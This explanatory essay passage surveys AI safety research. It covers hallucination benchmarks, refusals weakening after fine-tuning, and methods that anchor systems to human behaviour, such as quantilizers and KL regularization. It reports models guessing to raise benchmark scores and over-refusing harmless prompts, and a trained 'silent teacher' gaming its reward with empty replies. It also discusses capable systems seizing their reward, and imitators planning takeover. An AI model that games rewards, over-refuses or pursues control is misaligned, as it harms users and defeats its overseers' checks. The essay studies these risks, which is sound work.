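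| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |

Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on half of the questions it could not answer correctly, but only about a fifth of its definite answers were wrong (17 out of 82). It also answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model. Someone who can check the answers might reasonably prefer it, but Argon would be safer for anyone who acts on them without checking.

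Models can guess less without losing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on an older set of questions, the guessing rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. On the newer set, the rate rose from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for its successor.

A model can also get a low rate by declining too often. One that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and Jackson and colleagues note that its net score, also zero, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested. In a different test, *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 overused "I don't know", each declining about half of the questions. But declining can also reduce hallucinations. In the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8 percent of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated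 on 30 percent and Gemma on nearly 59 percent, because Llama declined far more often.

A model can decline to answer a question and still mislead the reader. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that don't exist. Researchers read 64 replies in which a model had declined to answer and found that 11 included false information, usually in remarks about related subjects. AA-Omniscience asks for short answers, which leaves less room for such remarks.

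A missing example can't easily explain rates as high as 59 percent, since these models can all write "I don't know" and the prompt gives them that option. Incentives are one possible explanation. Another is that a model overestimates its chance of being right, so it guesses even when it is trying to follow the instruction. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterward.

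Some scoring has started to change. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the firm's overall index and avoiding hallucination for another 5 percent. For a model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest, a wrong guess lowers the index as much as a right one raises it, so guessing raises its expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. HLE-Diamond, another knowledge test in the same index, is still scored only on whether the answer is right.

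### Refusals that weaken after harmless fine-tuning

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests mainly in safety training. Businesses then often fine-tune the finished model on their own examples, perhaps to make a tutor for high school students, and may assume that it will still decline those requests.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. The experiments used Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both already trained to refuse harmful requests. The harmless datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, which are popular collections of instructions and helpful answers, and a collection of questions about images.

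To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 rated the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Both models became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data.

This can happen partly because the fine-tuning loss is computed only on the new examples. If none of them is a refusal, a model can stop refusing without any increase in its loss. The L/ρ bound allows this for any state missing from the data. Every example also shows the model complying with a request, so a general shift toward complying may lower the loss.

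Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. One is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, so that training for helpfulness alone makes the model less likely to refuse. A fall in refusals doesn't show which is right, because a model that starts out refusing nearly every harmful request can only become more compliant, whether its behavior drifts at random or training pushes it that way. Fine-tuning on plain text with no requests in it would be a better test, because a fall in refusals there would point to forgetting.

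The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The researchers tested the models with greedy decoding, so if the probability of refusing a request fell from 55 to 45 percent, the recorded reply could switch from a refusal to full compliance, while a fall from 99 to 60 percent might not change the reply. The harmfulness scores therefore reflect what a user would see with greedy decoding, but they are a rough guide to how far training moved the probabilities.

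These models date from 2023, and newer ones may retain their refusals better. But when a developer fine-tunes a model of any age or size on helpful answers alone, the loss function does not directly reward preserving refusals, and a test of how well the tutor teaches algebra would not detect that they had disappeared.

### Mixing in safety examples

If refusals disappear because the new data lack them, adding some should help. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* while training models to follow instructions. Making 3 percent of the examples (a few hundred) safety demonstrations substantially improved the safety of a model like Meta's LLaMA, with no significant loss of capability or helpfulness on standard benchmarks.

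LLaMA was a general text model with little safety training, so the experiment mostly shows that a small share of examples can teach a model to refuse. Preserving a model's existing refusals should be no harder, but that is an inference from this result.

Harmful requests are rare and varied, like emergencies on the road. But much the same polite refusal suits thousands of different harmful requests, whereas a driver must brake in one emergency and swerve in another. A few hundred examples can therefore do much to teach a model this refusal, even if they cover only some of the requests.

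Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples caused a different failure, in which models refused safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 60 safety examples, each followed by a refusal, and in only five ordinary examples. Then 92 percent of the training examples with that word end in refusal. A model that relies on the word to decide when to refuse will not explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

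This kind of over-refusal happens partly because the data contain too few harmless requests that sound alarming. Adding more of them would teach the model not to refuse a request just because it contains an alarming word. Cutting the number of safety examples would also reduce over-refusal, but might bring back some of the harmful answers.

Incentives can undo this repair as well. If a developer's safety test contains only harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, just as a model that always says "I don't know" has a hallucination rate of zero. The developer has to include harmless prompts in the test so that refusing them lowers the score.

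### Small shares of a very large number

Safe responses may matter most in conversations with people in crisis, which are extremely rare among ordinary chats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculates that this is about 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which comes to about 560,000 people, some of whom are also in the first group.

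The share of messages is even smaller, with about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, containing explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. An average over ordinary messages can therefore hide bad responses to these rare ones, as it can for emergencies in driving data.

A random sample would need about two million messages to include 1,000 such messages. OpenAI instead tests its models on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. The table compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an update that October, showing the share of each version's replies that an automated grader found fully compliant with OpenAI's guidelines.

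| Subject of the test conversations | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so multiplying the remaining 9 percent by 1.2 million people would be a mistake. It estimates that in real use the update cut the rate of replies that fell short on suicide and self-harm by 65 percent, but it does not give the rate itself, so we can't tell how many people still received a poor reply.

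More than 170 clinicians supported the work, and some of them wrote ideal responses to mental health prompts. The rise from 27 to 92 percent within months seems consistent with a developer supplying missing examples. But OpenAI used its detailed guides to both teach and grade the model, so part of the rise may come from the model fitting those guides more closely.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also judged the updated model's answers, which is a more independent check than automated scoring. In hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found that it gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, an older model. For psychosis and other severe conditions, the reduction was 39 percent. These reductions are smaller than the automated scores might suggest, but the automated scores compared the updated model with a different older model. The clinicians agreed with each other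 only 71 to 77 percent of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can score such replies.

The estimates of how often crises occur are also uncertain, because OpenAI uses software to detect them. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one ordinary message in 2,000 would produce about as many false alarms as there are real cases. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

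### Medical emergencies that do not look like emergencies

Medical advice poses the same problem on a wider scale. Most people who ask about a headache or a cough do not need an ambulance, and scores on general health tests may not show how a model treats those who do. For example, HealthBench, listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, grades 5,000 health conversations against rubrics written by physicians, but emergency referrals are only one of its subjects.

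OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. On February 23, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a more direct test in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the study as the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians independently rated how urgently each patient needed care, as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. The American Academy of Family Physicians reports in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that the chatbot did well on semi-urgent and urgent cases. It rated 52 percent of emergencies as less urgent than they were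 and 65 percent of non-urgent cases as more urgent.

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports, for example, that the chatbot told patients to get evaluated within 24 to 48 hours when they had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acid in the blood, or when their breathing was about to fail. Ramaswamy said it handled textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions well, but struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious.

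A gap in medical writing for the public could explain that difference. Such writing repeatedly describes the signs of a stroke, always with the advice to call for help. Early respiratory failure can look like many milder problems, for which the usual advice is to see a doctor soon. This explanation is a guess, because the study did not examine the training data.

The errors at both ends of the scale also suggest that the chatbot tends to choose answers near the middle. A system that told everyone to see a doctor within a day or two would be roughly right for the middle groups and wrong for everyone else. Random slips of one level up or down would not alone explain this pattern, because they would cause more mistakes on the middle levels, where the chatbot can err in both directions, than at the ends, where it can err in only one.

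The 52 percent figure may not be accurate for real patients. The 960 responses came from only 60 cases, so a few hard emergencies, each repeated 16 times, could account for much of that figure. The right mix of obvious and subtle emergencies is also unclear, and a test with more strokes would have produced a lower figure.

Missing examples do not fully explain the chatbot's errors. According to Medical Economics, the chatbot sometimes identified warning signs in its explanations but still recommended delayed outpatient care. The driving models made a similar error when they correctly described a closed lane and then planned to drive straight on. NDTV also reports that the product's crisis alerts appeared in some scenarios involving suicidal thoughts but not in others.

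An incentive to be accurate could produce this combination of a noticed danger and mild advice. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of a true emergency. The most probable label is "not an emergency," and a system trained to pick the correct label as often as possible will choose it. Let D be the harm of delaying care in an emergency and V the harm of a needless hospital visit. Sending the patient to hospital has the lower expected harm whenever

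p × D > (1 − p) × V, that is, p > V/(V + D)

If delaying emergency care is 99 times as harmful as a needless hospital visit, sending a patient to hospital does less expected harm whenever the risk of an emergency is above 1 percent. The threshold would be 50 percent if the two errors were equally harmful. Among 1,000 patients with a 10 percent risk, sending everyone home is correct for 900 but leaves 100 emergencies untreated. That does as much harm as 9,900 needless visits, while sending everyone to hospital causes only 900.

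Lowering the threshold would catch more emergencies but would probably also send more non-urgent patients to hospital, and the chatbot already overrates the urgency of most non-urgent cases. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling the two groups apart, and examples of subtle emergencies and of alarming but harmless symptoms would help it do so. Researchers could find out how much each remedy might achieve by having the model estimate the probability of an emergency in every case. If the missed emergencies already get clearly higher probabilities than the non-urgent cases, a different threshold would catch many of them without new data.

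## Safety methods that treat usual human behavior as the baseline

Training that rewards the wrong thing can make a system behave very differently from any person. Several safety methods guard against this by taking ordinary human behavior, or a model of it, as a *base policy* and limiting how far the system can depart from it. This rules out many bizarre failures, but the methods measure departure by frequency, so they treat a common human error as closer to the base policy than a rare safe action.

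### Quantilizers

A system that maximizes a score may cause harm that the score doesn't measure. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. It also introduces the *quantilizer*, an alternative that MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper presented in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions people might take by their expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by how likely people are to take it. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to things that people sometimes do.

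Taylor's safety guarantee takes only two steps to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer keeps only the top q of the probability and scales it up to sum to 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by any cost c(a) that is never negative, and summing over all actions, gives

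Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The engineers don't need to know the cost function c. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000, and it never takes an action that people never take. According to MIRI, quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

The same guarantee offers little protection against a common error. Suppose a quantilizer copies drivers on British 30 mph roads, where 43 percent of cars speed, and is scored on arriving early. Suppose also, using invented values, that the expected harm is 1 for driving within the limit, 3 for speeding by a smaller amount and 20 for speeding by a larger amount.

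| q | Within the limit | Up to 10 mph over | More than 10 mph over | Expected harm | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 78% | 8% | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 9.8 | 25.4 |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 | 63.5 |

With q = 0.1, the car always speeds, and it exceeds the speed limit by more than 10 mph ten times as often as drivers do. This is still well within the bound, which allows up to ten times the harm caused by human drivers. Such a bound is reassuring when that harm is tiny, but not when people take the risk every day.

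*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits performance into the score U and a hidden part I that the designers left out, and the guarantee assumes that I averages no worse than −k when people act. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. A related post, *when to use quantilization*, explains that k should be small because, although teachers may forget to include some failures in the score, they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

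A habitual error breaks this assumption. An engineer who considers mild speeding normal may leave it out of the score and also record it in the demonstrations. The formula still holds, but k is then large, and with q = 0.1 the guarantee subtracts ten times k.

Benefits that the score leaves out cause a different problem. Suppose half of people's actions have an unscored benefit of 100 and the other half have an unscored harm of 100. Imitating people gives an average unscored value of zero. If the harmful actions score slightly better, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from them, and its average unscored value is −100. Carey proves that when unscored benefits and harms have no limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

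Carey also tested quantilizers based on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks, each with a score that was deliberately a poor measure of the real aim. A hopping robot, for instance, was scored on leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel forward and stay up. A reinforcement learner that pursued only the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the guarantee applied. He points out that real quantilizers only approximate the ideal one, because they learn from a sample of human behavior.

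The factor of 1/q can also multiply across decisions. Suppose 10 percent of drivers go fast and 10 percent follow too closely, independently, so 1 percent do both, and nearly all the danger comes from doing both. If driving fast and following closely each save time, a system that quantilizes its speed and its following distance separately, with q = 0.1 for each, does both every time, 100 times as often as people do. Quantilizing the combined choice would keep the factor at 10, but a system that makes thousands of decisions can't easily rank every possible sequence of them.

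### Copying the log where evidence is thin

Laroche and colleagues (2019) designed *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* for engineers who have only a log of someone else's decisions and want a better policy than the one that produced it (the logging policy). The engineers choose a minimum count. If an action was recorded fewer times than that in a given state, the new policy gives it the same probability there as the logging policy did. The remaining probability goes to the action with the best estimated outcome among those that meet the minimum. With high probability, the new policy performs at most slightly worse than the logging policy.

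Copying human behavior where evidence is thin is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it assumes that the people in the log acted acceptably in those cases. A log of 10,000 landing approaches would contain about 12 go-arounds from unstable ones. With a minimum count of 20, the new policy would go around from 3 percent of unstable approaches, as crews do, however well those 12 turned out. One variant of the method allows a policy to lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never to raise it, so the policy could stop going around altogether. A minimum count of 10 would let the policy go around more often, but the estimate of how safe go-arounds are would then rest on 12 cases.

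Emergencies nearly always fall below the minimum count. In the crossing table, the policy would copy the three drivers who braked for the running child, but it would have nobody to copy for the person lying on the crossing. The method can match human behavior in an emergency only if somebody knows what people would do in that situation.

### Treating the unfamiliar as forbidden

*Constraint inference* looks for things people never do, rather than copying what they do. Scobee and Sastry (2020) assume that engineers know what the recorded people were trying to achieve. Their algorithm calculates which routes somebody pursuing only that goal would probably take and compares them with the recorded routes. It then adds the constraint that best explains why some expected routes are missing from the recordings, and repeats this until another constraint would explain little more.

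Suppose a shortcut crosses a school playground, and the algorithm expects 30 percent of drivers to use it. If none of 100 recorded trips does, the probability that this happened by chance is close to zero (0.7¹⁰⁰), so drivers must be avoiding the playground for a reason. If the algorithm expects only 1 percent of drivers to use a shortcut, there is a 37 percent chance that none of 100 trips would include it, so its absence is only weak evidence that drivers are avoiding it.

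The inference works well for rules that nearly everyone obeys. It can't discover a rule against speeding from recordings in which 43 percent of cars speed, because a constraint that forbids a recorded trip is inconsistent with the data. It can also produce constraints that are too strict. Drivers rarely pass a queue on the hard shoulder, though this would save time. An algorithm might reasonably infer that the shoulder is off limits, and the car would then not use it even to avoid a stopped truck.

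Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe a similar problem in a later approach. A trained model estimates how likely each step is to belong with the demonstrations, and the algorithm multiplies these estimates over the trip. If every step in a 200-step trip gets 99 percent, the product is 13 percent, so a normal trip can look unsafe. A high reward can also draw the system into states that the model rates at about 50 percent. They propose scoring individual steps instead, so that a system that has strayed gains by returning to familiar states, but their method still treats states outside the demonstrations as probably unsafe.

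*Density methods* apply this idea directly, by keeping a system in states that are common in its data. The reason is practical, since a learned model predicts poorly in states it has rarely seen. A simple density limit can fail because a common action may lead somewhere unfamiliar a few steps later. The *Lyapunov density model* of Kang and colleagues (2022) looks ahead. It gives each action the lowest density that the system would have to pass through afterward if it did its best to stay in familiar states. When an action a in state s always leads to the same next state s′, this value is

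G(s,a) = min{ p(s,a), the largest G(s′,a′) over next actions a′ }

where p is the density of the data. A system that only takes actions with G above some limit can stay above that limit forever, if its models are accurate.

A density limit keeps the system's predictions reliable but doesn't make the predicted outcomes good. Landing from an unstable approach makes up 3.9 percent of all recorded approaches, and going around from one makes up 0.12 percent, so a limit of 1 percent would permit the landing and forbid the go-around. Rare situations can also arise outside the system's control. If a child runs into the road, every action available to a car may fall below the limit, which then gives no guidance.

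### Penalties for departing from a base policy

The most widely used method of this kind is *KL regularization*. During reinforcement learning, the engineers subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy π moves away from the base policy π₀:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the base. Engineers can instead set a *KL budget*, the most divergence they will allow. For language models, the base policy is usually a model trained to predict human text. The penalty stops the system from earning reward with strange text that a flawed reward model scores highly.

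If a system always takes the same action, its KL divergence from the base policy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the base policy gives that action. The divergences below use base policies that match the people in earlier examples.

| Situation | Always taking the riskier action | Always taking the safer action |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable approach | Landing, 0.03 nats | Going around, 3.5 nats |
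| Kidney-function alert | Dismissing it, 0.25 nats | Obeying it, 1.5 nats |
| British 30 mph road | Speeding, 0.84 nats | Keeping to the limit, 0.56 nats |

KL regularization penalizes going around over 100 times as much as landing. A large enough reward for safety can outweigh this penalty, so regularization favors the habitual error but doesn't make it inevitable.

The penalty is infinite for actions that the base policy never takes, which is its main attraction for safety. Other measures of distance lack this property. *Total variation*, for example, measures how much probability a policy moves from some actions to others. With a limit of 10 percent, a policy could give nearly a 10 percent probability to a catastrophic action that the base policy never takes. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that under such a limit, the only actions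 that gain probability are those that maximize reward. This is bad if the reward is flawed, even when the base policy perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

### Close to the imitator but far from the person

In practice, engineers have only an imperfect imitator trained on a trusted person's behavior, and staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever the person does. This does much less to stop the imitator from giving probability to actions the person never takes. Suppose the person never takes some dangerous action, but the imitator gives it a 1 percent probability. KL(person ‖ imitator) can still be as low as 0.01 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from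 the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the dangerous action.

Cohen and colleagues then ask how much unsafe behavior this kind of method would still allow from a capable system. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which starts with every hypothesis about the person that can be written as a computer program. It gives shorter programs more weight at first, adjusts the weights as it watches the person act, and predicts by taking the weighted average over all the hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues assume that earning close to the maximum reward is dangerous, since a sufficiently capable system might do so by taking control of its own reward.

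Their main theorem concerns an *unprecedented event*, meaning anything that has not happened before in the system's history. Once such an event E occurs, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and stays close to the imitator. The KL divergence is at most about

Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program that computes a given object, U is the goal, and E is the event. The last term involves the product of v and ξ, where v is the reward the policy must exceed and ξ is the probability the imitator assigns to the history so far. The constant d accounts for general code, such as a search through possible plans.

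For each hypothesis about the person, the proof constructs a modified copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterward predicts that the person will act to maximize U. The copy's program is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Because E has never happened, the two have made the same predictions so far, and no amount of data can have favored one over the other. When E happens, hypotheses holding at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore predict reward-maximizing behavior. The penalty for a policy that behaves this way is at most Δ bits.

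Suppose Δ is 20 bits (an invented figure, and real programs would probably be longer). The imitator then gives the dangerous behavior a weight of at least about one in a million. A system that adopts the behavior therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 14 nats in total, however long it continues.

The benefit of more training data grows very slowly. The amount of data does not appear in the bound. It matters only because more of the simple events have already occurred in a longer history, so the next unprecedented event takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

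The theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every possible program, so nobody can build it. A neural network might rule out the twins because of how it generalizes, or give them more weight than the ideal imitator does. The theorem therefore shows that good imitation alone doesn't make a KL limit safe, but it gives no estimate of the risk in a real system.

### The silent teacher

To test whether any of this happens in practice, the same researchers trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base policy was Mixtral, an open model trained to predict text, which also wrote the student's replies. After each reply, the teacher earned between 0 and 1 point, depending on how positive a separate model scored the student's words. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the teacher's total KL budget per conversation was either 10 or 20 nats.

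The teacher with a budget of 20 nats learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and each of its empty replies counted as neutral and earned half a point. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget on the first few empty replies. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher with 10 nats did the same less consistently.

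When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it usually preferred the version that had moved less far from the base model.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 85% | Base model, 71% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 89% | Base model, 96% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82% | 10 nats, 86% |

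A divergence budget of 20 nats is enough to make a system always do something that the base model does once in 485 million conversations (e²⁰), even though it averages only about 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise engineers to limit the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

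They also argue that the teacher moved further from human behavior than from the base model. Ten nats corresponds to one conversation in about 22,000, and they doubt that real teachers answer a worried student with repeated silence even that often. That is plausible, but they had no count of such conversations in Mixtral's training data. Web text includes blank templates and broken transcripts, in which one empty turn tends to follow another. The model may have correctly learned this pattern from text that doesn't record a conversation.

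The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a system can use a modest budget to switch a base model into a simple pattern, then keep it there using little more of the budget. The theorem also needs maximizing reward to be a simple pattern. The experiment doesn't show this, because silence would be simple whether or not it earned points. The experiment also produced only an unhelpful teacher, which is far from a dangerous one.

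### An imitator that asks for help

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen et al. developed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator what to do instead of guessing.

The imitator keeps a set of hypotheses that still have substantial weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it, and asks for help the rest of the time. Suppose three hypotheses about a driver put the probability of speeding at 40, 43 and 45 percent, and of keeping to the limit at 60, 57 and 55 percent. The imitator speeds 40 percent of the time, keeps to the limit 55 percent of the time and asks for help the other 5 percent. If something new happens, and one hypothesis gives braking a probability of 100 percent while another gives swerving 100 percent, the lowest probability of each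 action is zero, so the imitator always asks.

This fixes the problem with the KL limit. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do." As long as the true description of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a limit on the first also limits the second. The true description can be kept in the set with any probability short of certainty if the threshold for retaining hypotheses is low enough.

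The requests for help become rarer over time, and the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite, even over infinitely many steps. This still permits many requests. For example, if the probability fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, there could be about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

Like the ideal Bayesian imitator, this one is impossible to compute exactly, and nobody has a good approximation for large models. One obvious approach is to train several models and compare their answers, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe could happen, because all the models might fail to account for the same possibility. Asking a person what to do also takes time, which is acceptable for a chatbot but not for a car that must avoid a running child.

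Uncertainty about the person also does not reveal habitual errors. After enough data, every remaining hypothesis predicts that 43 percent of drivers speed, so the imitator makes no more queries about speeding.

### An imitator that is too sure

The Bayesian imitator allows for too many possibilities in a new situation, whereas neural networks can be overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied robots whose base policy predicts an average action μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀, which should be large when the prediction is uncertain. It found that σ₀ often shrank toward zero in states far from the demonstrations, where confidence was least justified.

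For a new policy with average action μ, the KL penalty includes the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

If the policy's action differs from the imitator's guess by 0.1, this term is 0.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1 and 50 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. The penalty for departing from a confident guess is therefore large, even when the guess is poor. The same problem could arise in a self-driving car if its base policy confidently predicted driving straight on in an unfamiliar emergency.

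Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect in a task where a simulated hand had to unlatch and open a door, using 25 demonstrations. The base policies they compared had the same average actions, which by themselves opened the door about 80 percent of the time, and differed only in their estimates of uncertainty. When the estimates came from neural networks, including groups of networks trained separately, the extra training lowered the success rate to 20 percent or less. Setting a minimum for σ₀ didn't solve the problem. With a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, success reached nearly 100 percent.

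These simulated tasks measured success, not harm, and the remedy conflicts with the advice from Cohen and colleagues. A Gaussian process loosens the penalty in unfamiliar states so that the robot can explore them. This works well in a simulator, where dropping a pen does no harm. Cohen and colleagues want the limit to be strictest in unfamiliar states when a capable system has a flawed reward. Both findings still suggest that a base policy should detect when it is outside its data.

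### What the guarantees promise

Much of this criticism holds the methods to guarantees their designers never claimed. A quantilizer's cost is guaranteed to be at most 1/q times the human cost, and baseline bootstrapping is guaranteed to produce a policy not much worse than the one in the log. Cohen and colleagues say they trust the demonstrator only to avoid the bad outcomes they are worried about. Someone who wants to stop a trading program from crashing the market can reasonably use traders as a base policy, even if those traders drive too fast.

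Engineers usually turn to these methods because they don't trust the score they would otherwise maximize, and maximizing a bad score can be far worse than copying human faults. In Carey's three tasks, quantilizers using a flawed score did better than the system that maximized it.

This defense is convincing for harms people reliably avoid, such as deliberately crashing a market. It is much weaker for harms people cause routinely, because a small multiple of a large harm is still large. It also depends on the system being in roughly the same position as the people it copies. For example, a self-driving car that reacts more slowly than a human may need to brake earlier than any human driver does.

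Engineers can choose a better base policy. If it is modeled on an airline whose crews go around from 99 percent of unstable approaches, always going around diverges from it by 0.01 nats, compared with 3.5 for a policy modeled on the whole industry. Engineers can also subtract a penalty learned from examples of bad behavior. Both methods require someone to decide which behavior is good, because that can't be determined from frequencies.

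### Is imitating people safe?

If departing from human behavior is the danger, one option is a system that only imitates people. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's AI control blog, considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. This seems to be a simple way to rule out most catastrophes, since the copycat would plot to take over the world only if its user would.

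Christiano objects that a machine often can't do exactly what a person does. In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully in about three seconds 95 percent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 percent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as a person does. By several natural measures, the best imitation is to knock them over every time. The robot then matches the person in 5 percent of trials, and the divergence KL(robot ‖ person) is 3 nats. If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, that divergence becomes infinite, because the person never does so. The user wants slow, successful stacking, which is missing from the demonstrations.

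The slower car has the same problem, since its safest behavior may be one that no driver shows. Arbital's essay concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid actions its user wouldn't take, and that users shouldn't even want that guarantee. The outcome depends on how the system approximates a target it can't reach. Christiano suggests falling back on maximization, for example by having people rate how well an action achieves the demonstrator's goal, though this brings back some of the risks of maximizing a score. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano worries that imitation may stop working as it is scaled up, not that it will become dangerous.

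Others think imitation learning could become dangerous. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* points out that human decisions come from planning, so a good imitator should learn to plan. It probably won't learn the human process exactly, and it might end up planning toward goals of its own.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator toward behavior indistinguishable from that of people.

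Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One, which they attribute to Krueger, is that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler description of behavior than "achieve it as a person would," so an imitator might learn to achieve the goal optimally. They reply that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like seizing control of the world to be sure of success, and that an imitator capable of seizing control could surely tell the two apart in its data.

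Another objection is that training might produce a hidden planner that imitates people until deployment and then pursues its own ends. They answer that during training such a planner would only approve the output of the part that actually predicts people, so further training would tend to replace it with something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive.

The case that an AI imitating humans would not cause extinction is fairly strong, but it doesn't rule out lesser harms. An imitator that would never take over the world could still roll through stop signs or land a plane from an unstable approach. A comment on *Just Imitate Humans?* adds that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them may not be either. The claim that no person has ever taken over the world also comes from a record in which no one had an advanced AI's abilities,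 so it doesn't show how people would behave with them.

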